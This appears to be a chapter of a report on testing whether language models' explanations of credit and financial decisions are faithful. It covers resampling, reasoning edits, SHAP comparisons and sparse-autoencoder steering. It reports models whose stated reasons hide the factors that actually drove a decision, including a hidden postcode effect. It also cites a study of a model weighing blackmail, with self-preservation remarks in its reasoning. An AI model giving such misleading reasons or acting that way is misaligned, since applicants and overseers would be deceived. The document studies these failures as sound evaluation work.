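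To test whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the agents' returns as if each day's portfolio had been the one chosen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days earlier. They did not run the agents again. If the choices were random, old portfolios should do as well as new ones. On Polymarket, delay lowered returns by about 2%, while on shares a two-day delay raised them by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents responded to current market signals and that delay systematically harmed them, but the result for shares offers little support for that conclusion. Their published formula also covers fewer days as the delay grows, with only 18 of the 50 left at a delay of 16 days, so the returns for different delays cover different periods.

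Even a large and consistent loss from delay would not show why an agent traded. The calculation uses only portfolios and prices, so the results would be the same whatever rationales accompanied the trades. A simple rule that bought whatever had risen the day before could also lose money if its trades came late.

In a separate analysis, Yu and colleagues used another language model to record whether each rationale mentioned the agent's current holdings, past prices or news. The rationales mentioned news most often, then past prices, and many mentioned more than one of the three. These counts describe what the agents wrote, and an agent that receives news every day can mention it each time whether or not it affects the portfolio.

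In late August, for example, the agents' average cash holding fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days as technology shares rose. GPT-4.1 wrote that it was buying more of these shares after strong earnings and positive comments from analysts. Its prompt also contained the rising prices, so these could have caused the purchases, with the earnings serving only as a plausible justification. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the earnings news, run the agent again with the same prices and holdings, and see whether it still bought the shares.

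## Testing the reasons a language model gives

A bank can use a language model to explain decisions in two ways. The language model can decide an application itself and write down its reasons, as in the Erste Bank prototype. Alternatively, a conventional credit model decides, attribution software calculates how much each input contributed, and the language model only turns those numbers into sentences. In the second case, the text is accurate if it matches the attribution, and the attribution needs the tests already described. In the first case, there is no attribution to match, so the tester has to change the application file or the reasoning and see whether the decision changes.

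### Narrating another model's attribution

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested how well language models can describe separate credit models. They trained a logistic regression and a model made of decision trees on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They then ranked the features behind each prediction, using the weights of the logistic regression and SHAP for the tree model.

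When the prompt contained this ranking, the language models only had to return it as a list, and they did so correctly in 2,999 of 3,000 outputs. In the other output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" for a feature that covered two years. An applicant who received that reason would have checked the wrong period for late payments.

Results were much worse when the prompt left out the ranking and asked for the four most important features. The table shows the average share of the four that matched the reference ranking. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would match 16.7% on average.

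| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | Trees, no examples | Trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Two of the models did worse than chance on the regression, which may reflect problems with the reference ranking as much as with the models. Geng and colleagues multiplied each weight by the borrower's value without subtracting an average. Unless they had centred the inputs first, this compares every borrower with one whose entries are all zero, and a feature can rank highly for everybody because its values are far from zero. A language model that picked out what was unusual about a borrower would then score badly. Still, the models copied a supplied ranking almost perfectly but reached at most 51.5% agreement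 when they had to guess it, and a lender that can supply the ranking has no reason to ask for a guess.

The experiment used ranked lists, so it does not show what happens when a model writes prose. A sentence can add a direction, a size or a cause that the attribution lacks. For example, a model might turn "your card balances raised your score", which is an input claim, into "your card balances make you likely to default", which is an untested outcome claim. A lender can check for this by comparing each sentence with the attribution numbers. It can also give the model a deliberately scrambled ranking for some test applicants. The text should follow the scrambled order. If it restores a more sensible order, the model is drawing on its general knowledge of lending instead of copying the ranking.

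### Changing the file and sampling again

When a language model makes the decision, its stated reasons require a different test. The analyst changes a factor that the reasons mention and, separately, one that they omit. She also edits the reasoning text and has the model continue from the edited version. She repeats every condition many times, including the original, because the model's output is partly random and a single changed decision could be due to chance.

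Suppose a language model refuses an applicant and cites her low income as the reason. The lender runs the original file 100 times, then runs it 100 times with a higher income and 100 times with a different postcode, which the model did not cite. If a share p of n runs ends in approval, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

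| File | Approvals in 100 runs | Standard error | Change from original | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 4.9 | | |
| Higher income | 44 | 5.0 | +4 | 7.0 |
| Different postcode | 71 | 4.5 | +31 | 6.7 |

The postcode clearly affects the decision. The change of 31 points is more than four standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 44 points. The change for income is smaller than its standard error, with an interval from about −10 to +18 points. The runs therefore give no evidence that income affects the decision, but they do not rule out a moderate effect. If the true effect were 4 points, the lender would need about 2,400 runs of each file for an 80% chance of detecting it.

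Approvals were 27 points higher with the new postcode than with the higher income (standard error 6.7), so this change of postcode had a larger effect than this change of income. For this applicant, the stated reason left out the more important of the two factors. A US lender that listed only "income" in her refusal notice would probably be omitting a principal reason.

The result may mislead if the rise in income is too small to remove the problem the model described. If the model wrote that repayments would take half of the applicant's income, a rise that brings them down to 45% is a poor test. The analyst should also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the application number, because some models react to almost any edit. She should test at the settings the bank uses. If the bank makes the model always choose its most likely next word, the model may give the same refusal every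 time, which hides how close the decision was.

A test should count the reasons as well as the verdicts. If most refusals of the higher-income file still cite low income, the income entry has little effect on whether the model gives that reason. If 20 of the 60 original refusals had mentioned the postcode, the problem would be unreliable reporting rather than complete omission, and a bank that read only one output could easily have missed it.

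A lender can learn little about a language model's other decisions from one applicant's case. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. One of its three tasks is loan approval, with 2,500 synthetic applications. The method pairs each application with an edited version and applies McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the decision changed. It also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of factors tried.

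For example, suppose changing a factor turns 60 refusals into approvals and 30 approvals into refusals. If the factor had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and an imbalance this large would occur about 0.16% of the time. That would be convincing if the analyst had tested only this factor, but if she had tested 40, the corrected threshold would be 0.05/40, or 0.125%, and the factor would narrowly miss it. The correction reduces false alarms, but a factor left off the final list may still have an effect. Since the US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, a bank has to decide how to balance false alarms against missed effects.

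### Comparing stated reasons with SHAP

Some researchers have instead compared what a language model says about its decisions with SHAP values computed from the same model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this for three tasks: predicting which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which LendingClub borrowers would repay, and which Hong Kong finance professionals would lose their licences within a month. The researchers gave four language models, untrained on these tasks, the features of each case and asked for a probability.

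In a separate prompt, the researchers named one feature at a time and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They scored each answer against the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values across a sample of 250 cases. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy in the table is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

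| Model | Average accuracy | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked for a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.64 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.61 | 28.9% | 37.2% |

These percentages rest on only 47 features, so each has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points. Gemma did better than guessing, but Qwen and Mistral did not clearly do so. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models judged a feature by words in its name, such as "profit", rather than by how they used it, and propose replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this bias.

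The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" outcome was bankruptcy. If a model called high profits "positive" because they are good for the company, its answer would be scored as a claim that profits raise the risk of bankruptcy. In the loan task, the positive outcome was full repayment, so the two meanings of "positive" coincide. Average agreement with written reasons was 52% for loans, 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. Three tasks are too few to show that the wording caused the difference, but a lender that repeats the test should ask whether a higher value raises or lowers the model's estimate.

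A companion study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at LendingClub loans. The three language models had accuracies of 0.61 to 0.67, while LightGBM, a standard program that builds models from decision trees, reached 0.73. All three language models generated the statement that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values were consistent with this for two of them. For Gemma 2 9B, high ratios had positive SHAP values, meaning that they raised its predicted chance of repayment. Gemma's statement was therefore apparently wrong about its own predictions, although a loan officer would have found it sensible.

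But agreement with SHAP would not have proved that the statement was faithful. Anyone who knows a little about lending would say that heavy debt makes repayment less likely. That answer agrees with SHAP for any model that treats debt in the usual way, even if the person has never seen the model. A language model can also agree with SHAP by repeating common knowledge that happens to shape its predictions. Features that the model uses in an unusual way, like Gemma's debt ratio, best distinguish self-knowledge from common knowledge.

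SHAP values also depend on the choices discussed earlier, including what replaces a missing entry. Both studies used five representative records as replacements and averaged over four random orders of the features, to limit how often they had to run the language models. A different set of replacements could change some of the signs. Reducing the values to a correlation loses more information. Suppose a model treats small and large loans as risky, with SHAP values of +10 for both and −20 for medium loans. If the three sizes are equally common and evenly spaced, the correlation is zero and the scheme records the feature as neutral, although it affects every prediction.

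Disagreement does not prove unfaithfulness either. The feature questions in both studies were about a feature in general rather than a particular applicant, so the answers were closer to general beliefs about lending than to explanations of a decision. An analyst can test whether debt affected a particular refusal by changing the debt entry and sampling the model again, without using SHAP.

The models were also small and are now old, with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters and release dates around 2024. The first study prompted its models to give a probability without doing any calculations. The Erste Bank prototype ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model. The results justify testing a language model's account of itself, but they don't reliably show how often a current model's account would fail.

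### Predicting what the model will do next

A more capable model can still state a rule it does not follow. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 artificial tasks, each with 60 labelled points on a plane, arranged in patterns such as circles, spirals or a checkerboard. The model had to label new points and explain the rule it had used, and the researchers drew the boundary that this rule implied.

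| Predictions fit the pattern | Stated rule fits the pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The stated rule therefore missed the pattern in 14 of the 20 tasks. But a rule is faithful if it matches the model's predictions, even if it doesn't match the data. In the 10 tasks where both the predictions and the rule were wrong, the model may have followed its bad rule exactly, and the table cannot show whether it did. The clear evidence of a mismatch comes from the other 10 tasks, where the predictions were right but the rule was wrong in 4. The researchers also judged the fit by eye.

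Even the 6 successes do not show that the model's explanations describe how it reached its answers. Across all 20 tasks, copying the label of the nearest known point reproduced 91% of the model's predictions. A model could classify points as inside or outside a circle by comparing each one with its neighbours, then correctly describe the boundary as a circle. That description would help a reader predict the model's answers but would not explain how the model reached them.

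Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make that kind of prediction their test. A language model answers a question about a case and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. If the explanation reveals how the first model decides, the second guess should be right more often. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is

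(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is one third. A gain of 1 means the predictor makes no mistakes when given the explanations, and a negative gain means the explanations make it less accurate.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The cases in each pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users.

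This is better evidence for stated reasons than the comparisons with SHAP, because it measures what the model does and uses much stronger models. To test how much of the gain depends on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. In all five families, the replacements preserved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it came from reasoning that another capable model could supply. The remaining difference was consistent, which suggests that self-knowledge also contributed.

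The average also includes serious failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, an explanation left all five predictors with the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and hit four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it followed the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Gains were lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on predicting diabetes, at 43%.

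None of the seven datasets involved a credit decision, although two concerned income and bank marketing. A lender could run the same test on its own files, but the result would depend on which files it paired. In the invented case, somebody who read that the model had refused the applicant for her low income would expect another refusal at the new postcode, and would be wrong in 71 of 100 runs. If none of the lender's pairs differed in postcode, the test would not detect this error and the explanation could score well.

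Random variation in a model's answers also limits the score. If a model makes the same decision in 71% of runs, nobody can predict that decision correctly more than 71% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

### Editing the reasoning

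Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer depends on that reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested this with an agent built on GPT-4o. After the agent answered a question, the method reversed the logic of its first reasoning step and let it continue from there. A second model compared the two answers, and the method recorded a violation if they were nearly identical even though the edit contradicted the original step.

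The violation rate was 96% for scientific questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the edited step denied that humans cause climate change, yet the agent gave almost the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning often does not produce the answer and that the model relies instead on what it learned in training. The paper describes a dataset of 500 questions but bases its overall violation rate of 77% on 30 audited reasoning texts. Thirty texts are too few to produce both the 92% and the 96%, so the number of cases behind each figure is unclear.

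The answer may also stay unchanged because the agent rejects the false statement. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often recognised the contradiction and returned to its original view, as a careful loan officer would if someone put a false statement in her notes. If the agent wrote "that premise is wrong" and then reasoned its way to the right answer, the later text may have influenced that answer.

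Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, allow for this. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, each with a piece of flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. They place it at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, a model has to meet three conditions:

- its original reasoning and answer agree with each other;
- after the insertion, its text still forms a coherent chain, so that if it abandons the flawed argument, it identifies what was wrong;
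- the insertion changes the position taken in its reasoning or its answer.

The test includes only cases where the inserted argument opposes the model's original position. Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful, mostly because the text after the insertion was incoherent. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often failed at the start of this text, where their new reasoning departed from the flawed argument with no explanation of what was wrong with it. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families more often failed at the end, where the explanation or answer did not match the new reasoning. Larger models were not always more faithful: Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 28%.

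*Project Ariadne* and *RFEval* measure different things, and their results on mathematics seem to contradict each other. Mathematics had by far the fewest violations in *Project Ariadne* but one of the lowest rates of faithfulness in *RFEval*, at 28%. In *Project Ariadne*, an agent passes if its answer changes, even if the new answer makes no sense. In *RFEval*, a model that corrects a planted error without stating the correction fails, even though its answer is right. A bank should decide which behaviour it cares about before it adopts either score. A model that follows every planted error would look faithful in both studies but would be unsuitable for deciding loans.

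Training seems to affect faithfulness. In two model families, Han and colleagues compared versions trained on worked examples with versions then given reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards correct final answers. Faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. This makes sense if the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning matches the answer, but two families are limited evidence.

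Outsiders have difficulty running such tests on the commercial models that banks are most likely to buy. Han and colleagues explain that some providers check that nobody has altered the reasoning text. When the researchers put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had said. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the cases, so their study could include leading commercial models. Providers have since released newer models, and a bank would need to repeat the test on the version it uses.

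### When an edited step creates a new case

Suppose the analyst replaces the sentence "her income is too low for this loan" in the model's reasoning with "her income is ample" and lets the model continue. The file still shows a low income. If the model refuses the loan anyway, the original sentence may have had no effect on the decision, or the model may have detected that the new sentence contradicts the file. The edit has created reasoning that the model would never have produced by itself, so the result may be weak evidence about the original decision.

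In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect of a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning depends on where the sentence comes from. They used scenarios in which a model acting as an assistant might blackmail somebody or report wrongdoing, and inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other reasoning texts. For the rest, the researchers had the model continue from the same point many times and chose a continuation that expressed the same idea. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the unwanted behaviour.

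An analyst who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that a model's reasoning does not affect its answer. *Project Ariadne* and *RFEval* both insert text from another source, so their results may understate how much the original reasoning mattered.

The alternative is to cut the text just before the sentence being tested and let the model continue from there many times. A standard language model chooses each sentence using only the preceding text and chance, so no hidden common cause can link the sentence to the decision. With the earlier text held fixed, observing the sentence therefore shows the same effect on the decision as inserting it. With borrowers, observing a characteristic almost never shows the effect of changing it.

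As *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out, new continuations often repeat the old sentence in other words, so the analyst should compare the ones that differ in meaning. Suppose 70 of 100 continuations still include the claim that the income is too low. Of those 70, 21 end in approval, as do 18 of the other 30. The approval rates are 30% and 60%, a difference of 30 points with a standard error of about 10. Had she compared all 100 continuations, 39 of which end in approval, with those that keep the sentence, she would have found a difference of only 9 points.

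The idea may also return later in the text. Discarding every run in which it returns would tend to leave the runs that were heading for approval anyway. Macar and colleagues instead intervene each time the idea reappears and count how many attempts it takes to remove it. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed the decision, although a reader might have taken them for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect on the decision.

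A stated reason can also affect a decision without revealing what led the model to give it. Macar and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B assess identical résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnic groups. Its reasoning rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity. But the name changed how often it made certain remarks, such as calling the candidate overqualified, and these remarks affected whether it offered an interview.

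The postcode could work in the same way, and the lender can test this by moving the reasoning from one file to another. Macar and colleagues did this with 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint had pushed a model towards a wrong answer. They took reasoning that never mentioned the hint and placed it under the same question with the hint removed. The more of this reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible.

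For the invented applicant, the analyst would take the reasoning from each of the 100 original runs, cut it off before the verdict, and place it under the file with the new postcode. If about 40 runs end in approval, as they did with the original file, the postcode acts through the written reasoning. For example, it may make the model more likely to describe the same income as too low. The lender could then look for this effect by comparing how often each reason appears under different postcodes. If about 71 are approved, the postcode affects the verdict without passing through the text, and reading the reasons would not reveal it.

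## Testing explanations by changing a model's internal states

If a new postcode changes a language model's verdict but not its written reasons, an analyst has to look for the effect inside the model. She can alter one part of the calculation while it runs and see whether the verdict changes, which is the kind of test a process claim needs. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the companies that sell the leading models keep private. Researchers have therefore worked mostly with small models that anyone can download. A bank that buys a commercial model would have to ask the provider to run the test.

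### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a state

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which every layer updates. The model has to represent more concepts than the list has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. An analyst therefore learns very little from reading the list directly.

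A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite this state as a few active components. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used one that Google DeepMind had released for its model Gemma-2-9B-IT. It turns the 3,584 numbers of a state into 131,072 components, nearly all of them zero for any given token. If r is the state and z the list of components, then

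z = f(W_e r + b_e) and r̂ = W_d z + b_d.

The first equation computes the components and the second rebuilds the state from them. Training chooses the weights W and b to minimise

(squared distance between r and r̂) + λ × (number of active components),

where λ sets how strongly the researchers favour using few components. The language model itself does not change.

Each component has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the state. The rebuilt state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its component's value, plus a constant. For example, suppose the state is (2, 1.5) and the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The state equals 2 times the first direction plus 1.5 times the second, but it also equals 2.5 times the third. Both versions are exact, but training favours the one that uses a single component.

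Researchers usually label a component by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and having another language model describe what those passages have in common. Chen and colleagues instead started with a list of 46 economic topics, such as leverage and monetary policy. They had a GPT model write example phrases for each topic, then assigned each component to the topic whose phrases activated it most strongly and selectively. This left 7,278 components with an economic label.

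A component can be active without affecting the model's decision. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study by two Barclays analysts (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), flagged invented loan notes in which components linked to bias made up a large share of the active ones. The share was 41% for a note that called a single mother with irregular income a high risk, and 25% for a note that mentioned only income and debt. But those components might respond to any mention of a single mother, even in a model whose decision did not depend on it. To find out whether the components affect the decision, the analyst has to change them and see whether the decision changes.

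### Removing, strengthening and copying

Let d be a component's direction, z its value in the applicant's run, and z′ its value when the model reads a matched case. Three interventions add different multiples of d to the state:

- removing the component adds −z d;
- strengthening it, which researchers call steering, adds α d, where the analyst chooses α;
- copying its value from the matched case, often called patching, adds (z′ − z) d.

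The model then finishes its calculation from the altered state. A change in the decision could still have several causes, so the analyst needs four controls.

One control is to rebuild the internal state without editing it. The rebuilt state never matches the original exactly, and this difference alone can change the model's decision. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 1.2 normally, 1.3 after an unedited reconstruction, and 0.5 after a reconstruction with one component removed. The effect of removing the component is the difference between the two reconstructions, a fall of 0.8. Comparing with the original state would understate it as 0.7. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured every effect against an unedited reconstruction for this reason. When steering the model, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by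 adding the change directly to the original state.

The analyst should also test randomly chosen components, since almost any large change to the model's internal state may alter the output. These components must be active, and changing them must shift the state by about as much as changing the component under test. Removing a component that is already zero changes nothing, so it is too weak a comparison.

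She should try several strengths, including values the component reaches on real files. Chen and colleagues found that very strong steering stops the model from producing coherent text. An effect that appears only near that point is weak evidence about ordinary decisions. Finally, she should check outputs that should not change. If strengthening a component for debt also changes the model's answers about geography, she has probably disrupted the model as a whole.

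### A worked example of mediation

Suppose a language model reads the applicant's file and its log-odds of refusal are 1.2, a probability of about 77%. For a matched file with a higher income, the log-odds are −0.3, or about 43%. The analyst can calculate these from the probabilities the model gives to the words "refuse" and "approve", without running it repeatedly. If the model writes out its reasoning first, she has to hold that text fixed or repeat the test over many texts.

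She then runs the applicant's file again and replaces one component with its value from the matched run. The log-odds fall to 0.7. The two files differ by 1.5 in total, so the component carries

(1.2 − 0.7)/1.5 = 1/3

of the difference. In the language of causal inference, the component is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. The other two-thirds reach the verdict by other routes. At 0.7 the model still favours refusal, so this component alone did not decide the case.

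The calculation depends on several assumptions. The files must differ only in income, since otherwise the component may be carrying the effect of another difference. Their tokens must line up so that the analyst copies each value to the matching place. The model must also process the mixed state normally, even though no real file would produce it.

The share also depends on the scale and the direction of copying. Copying lowers the probability of refusal from 77% to 67%, which is 29% of the total fall in probability. If the analyst instead copied the applicant's value into the matched file and the log-odds rose from −0.3 to 0.6, the share would be 60%. Such a gap between the two directions would mean that the component interacts with other parts of the state, and she should report both shares.

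The analyst sets both the income entry and the component herself, so hidden confounders, a common problem in studies of people, do not arise here.

The same example shows why the choice of intervention matters. Suppose three components have the values below, and each has a constant per-unit effect on the log-odds.

| Component | Value: applicant, matched case | Effect per unit | After strengthening by 4 | After removal | After copying |
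|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment burden | 3, 1 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Short credit history | 2, 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Fraud warning | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The fraud component has the largest effect when strengthened, but it was inactive in this case and did not contribute to the refusal. Strengthening shows only that a component can affect a decision. Removing the credit-history component shows that the refusal depended partly on the applicant's short credit history, and copying it shows that it played no part in the difference that income made. To claim that a component did affect the original decision, an analyst must therefore remove it or copy it in the original case.

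### Steering in financial language models

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-IT to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US Treasury bonds. Strengthening a component associated with risk aversion steadily raised the probability of choosing Treasuries. Telling the model in words to be 10% or 20% more risk-averse made that probability jump suddenly, and such instructions also produced jumps in GPT-5.5. The rise under steering was steady partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that moved the probability in roughly equal steps.

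The written instruction also changed more than risk aversion. With an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse, the largest change in another topic was about half as big as the change in risk aversion. Researchers who give a model a personality in the prompt and attribute its choices to one trait may therefore be measuring the effects of several traits.

The paper includes a good check on decisions that steering should not change. The model had to choose between two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. It chose the better project at every steering strength, but strong enough written instructions made it choose the worse one. A second question, about whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise, gave similar results. However, Chen and colleagues report no test of steering in random directions of equal size, so the results don't show how much of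 the shift towards Treasuries was specific to the chosen component.

Another experiment used 2.1 million Reuters news alerts from 2015 to 2024. Without steering, the model classified 67.6% of them as positive. Weakening and strengthening a component for positive sentiment moved this share between 58.4% and 77.4%, while written instructions moved it between 0% and 92.6%. Weakening the component also raised the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy that traded on the model's answers from 4.24 to 4.51. Chen and colleagues interpret the steering as a gradual shift in the model's threshold for good news. Steering could be compared with leaving the model unchanged and requiring a higher probability before counting an alert as positive. If that raised the Sharpe ratio as much, the gain would not depend on having found the right component.

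Chen and colleagues' clearest example of correcting a mistake concerns the 2008 financial crisis. Given news from that period, the model forecast a rise in the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, whereas professional forecasters expected a fall. Its explanation was that frightened investors would buy Treasury bills and push up their rates, but buying pushes rates down. Chen and colleagues then strengthened the component most closely associated with quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank). After this change, the model forecast a fall and cited the central bank's response.

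The experiment does not establish their claim that the original error was overlooking the central bank. Strengthening any component that lowers interest-rate forecasts could correct a forecast that was too high, whatever the cause. A better test would take the component's value from an article where the model correctly predicted a cut, copy it into the run that went wrong, and check whether the error disappeared without amplifying that value.

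The paper also compares the model's internal activity with its stated reasons. For each of 14 economic forecasts, the model divided 100 points among the topics it identified as relevant. Chen and colleagues then estimated each topic's contribution by multiplying the value of every component by the forecast's sensitivity to it, which approximates the effect of removing the component. Across the 46 topics, the points and the estimated contributions were not significantly correlated for four forecasts, including Treasury bills and top-rated corporate bonds, but they agreed substantially for some others.

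Chen and colleagues call this a "stark disconnect" in their abstract, which seems too strong. The contributions are estimates that they did not check by removing the components. They also averaged positive and negative contributions over each month's articles before taking the absolute value. A topic that raised the forecast for half the articles and lowered it for the other half could therefore appear unimportant, even if the model's explanation correctly identified it as important.

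The Barclays study used a smaller model, Gemma-2B, to sort financial statements into five grades from very negative to very positive. Tatsat and Shater strengthened a component that concerned credit risk, according to a description generated by the model itself, and compared the model's grades with those given by people.

| Human grade | Model's grade | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
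| Very positive | Very positive | 654 | 953 |
| Very positive | Somewhat positive | 769 | 473 |
| Neutral | Somewhat positive | 132 | 36 |

They conclude that attention to credit risk improved the grading. But the table would look much the same if steering had only made the model less likely to answer "somewhat positive". They don't report results for steering random components or for a range of steering strengths, either of which would help distinguish between these explanations.

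Tatsat and Shater also tried copying in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They ran the model on pairs of sentences about finance and copied one head's output at a time from the correct version to the corrupted one. Several heads in layers 8 and 10 favoured the right answer, and some in layer 9 favoured the wrong one. But in their example, both sentences say that a company's revenue grows steadily and differ only in whether the share price will "increase" or "decrease". The sentences would have to differ in revenue to show which heads carry information about it.

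### A market model that failed its controls

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, withdrew most of their own earlier findings after adding controls. They had trained a six-layer model of the Mamba type, which reads a sequence while updating a running memory, on about 21 years of daily data for large US companies. From its components they could tell rising, falling and sideways markets apart perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 is 1 only if a classifier finds every case and raises no false alarms.)

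The market labels came from variables that were also among the model's inputs, and an extra training task had taught the model to predict those labels. Roy and colleagues removed three of the overlapping inputs and the extra task, and corrected the list of companies to include only those in the index at the time. The score fell to 0.398. A simple regression on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and components from an untrained model with random weights scored 0.364. The earlier perfect score depended on both the overlapping inputs and the extra task, since neither alone gave more than about 0.40.

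Controls also changed the conclusion from the removal tests. An earlier version reported that components for falling markets mattered 14 times as much in those markets as in others. Roy and colleagues then chose components by how much they varied, without using the market labels. Removing these changed the internal state by 0.98 to 0.995 on their scale in all three kinds of market, compared with 0.12 to 0.24 for random components. The components were important, but not specifically in falling markets, so Roy and colleagues withdrew the claim.

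They also measured the effect on the model's forecasts of five-day returns. Removing all the components that were ever active in the last layer raised the mean squared error by 0.122, while removing the same number of random components raised it by 0.000019. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's forecasts were already slightly worse than always predicting the average return. The removal therefore couldn't have taken away any forecasting skill, and a rise of about 66 times the model's normal error suggests that it broke the forecasts. Also, only 67 components were active in that layer, so if the random ones were drawn from the whole set, most were probably already zero.

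Roy and colleagues accept only that information from these components reaches the output. Their attempt to rebuild the forecast from the active components alone also failed, so the autoencoder may have lost something the forecast needed. A few components did closely follow an index of financial stress that the model had never received, with correlations of up to 0.79, but this may be because the index moves with the volatility figures the model did receive.

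### SHAP scores for components

Removing thousands of components one by one is slow, so an attribution method that predicts which ones matter would help. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP could do this for GPT-2 Small, using film reviews and an autoencoder with 32,768 components. They trained two simple classifiers to predict from the components whether a review was positive, and calculated SHAP values for both. They then strengthened each of 116 components inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

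| Rank correlation with the measured effect | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP partly indicated which components had large effects, but not whether they made the model more positive or more negative. For the neural network, SHAP and two other attribution methods correlated more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the components' actual effects. As with the commercial credit tools, agreement between methods was poor evidence that any of them was right.

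The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP because its values explained the classifiers, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A classifier can rely on a component that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word. Still, an analyst who trains a classifier on a bank's language model and explains the classifier would have the same problem.

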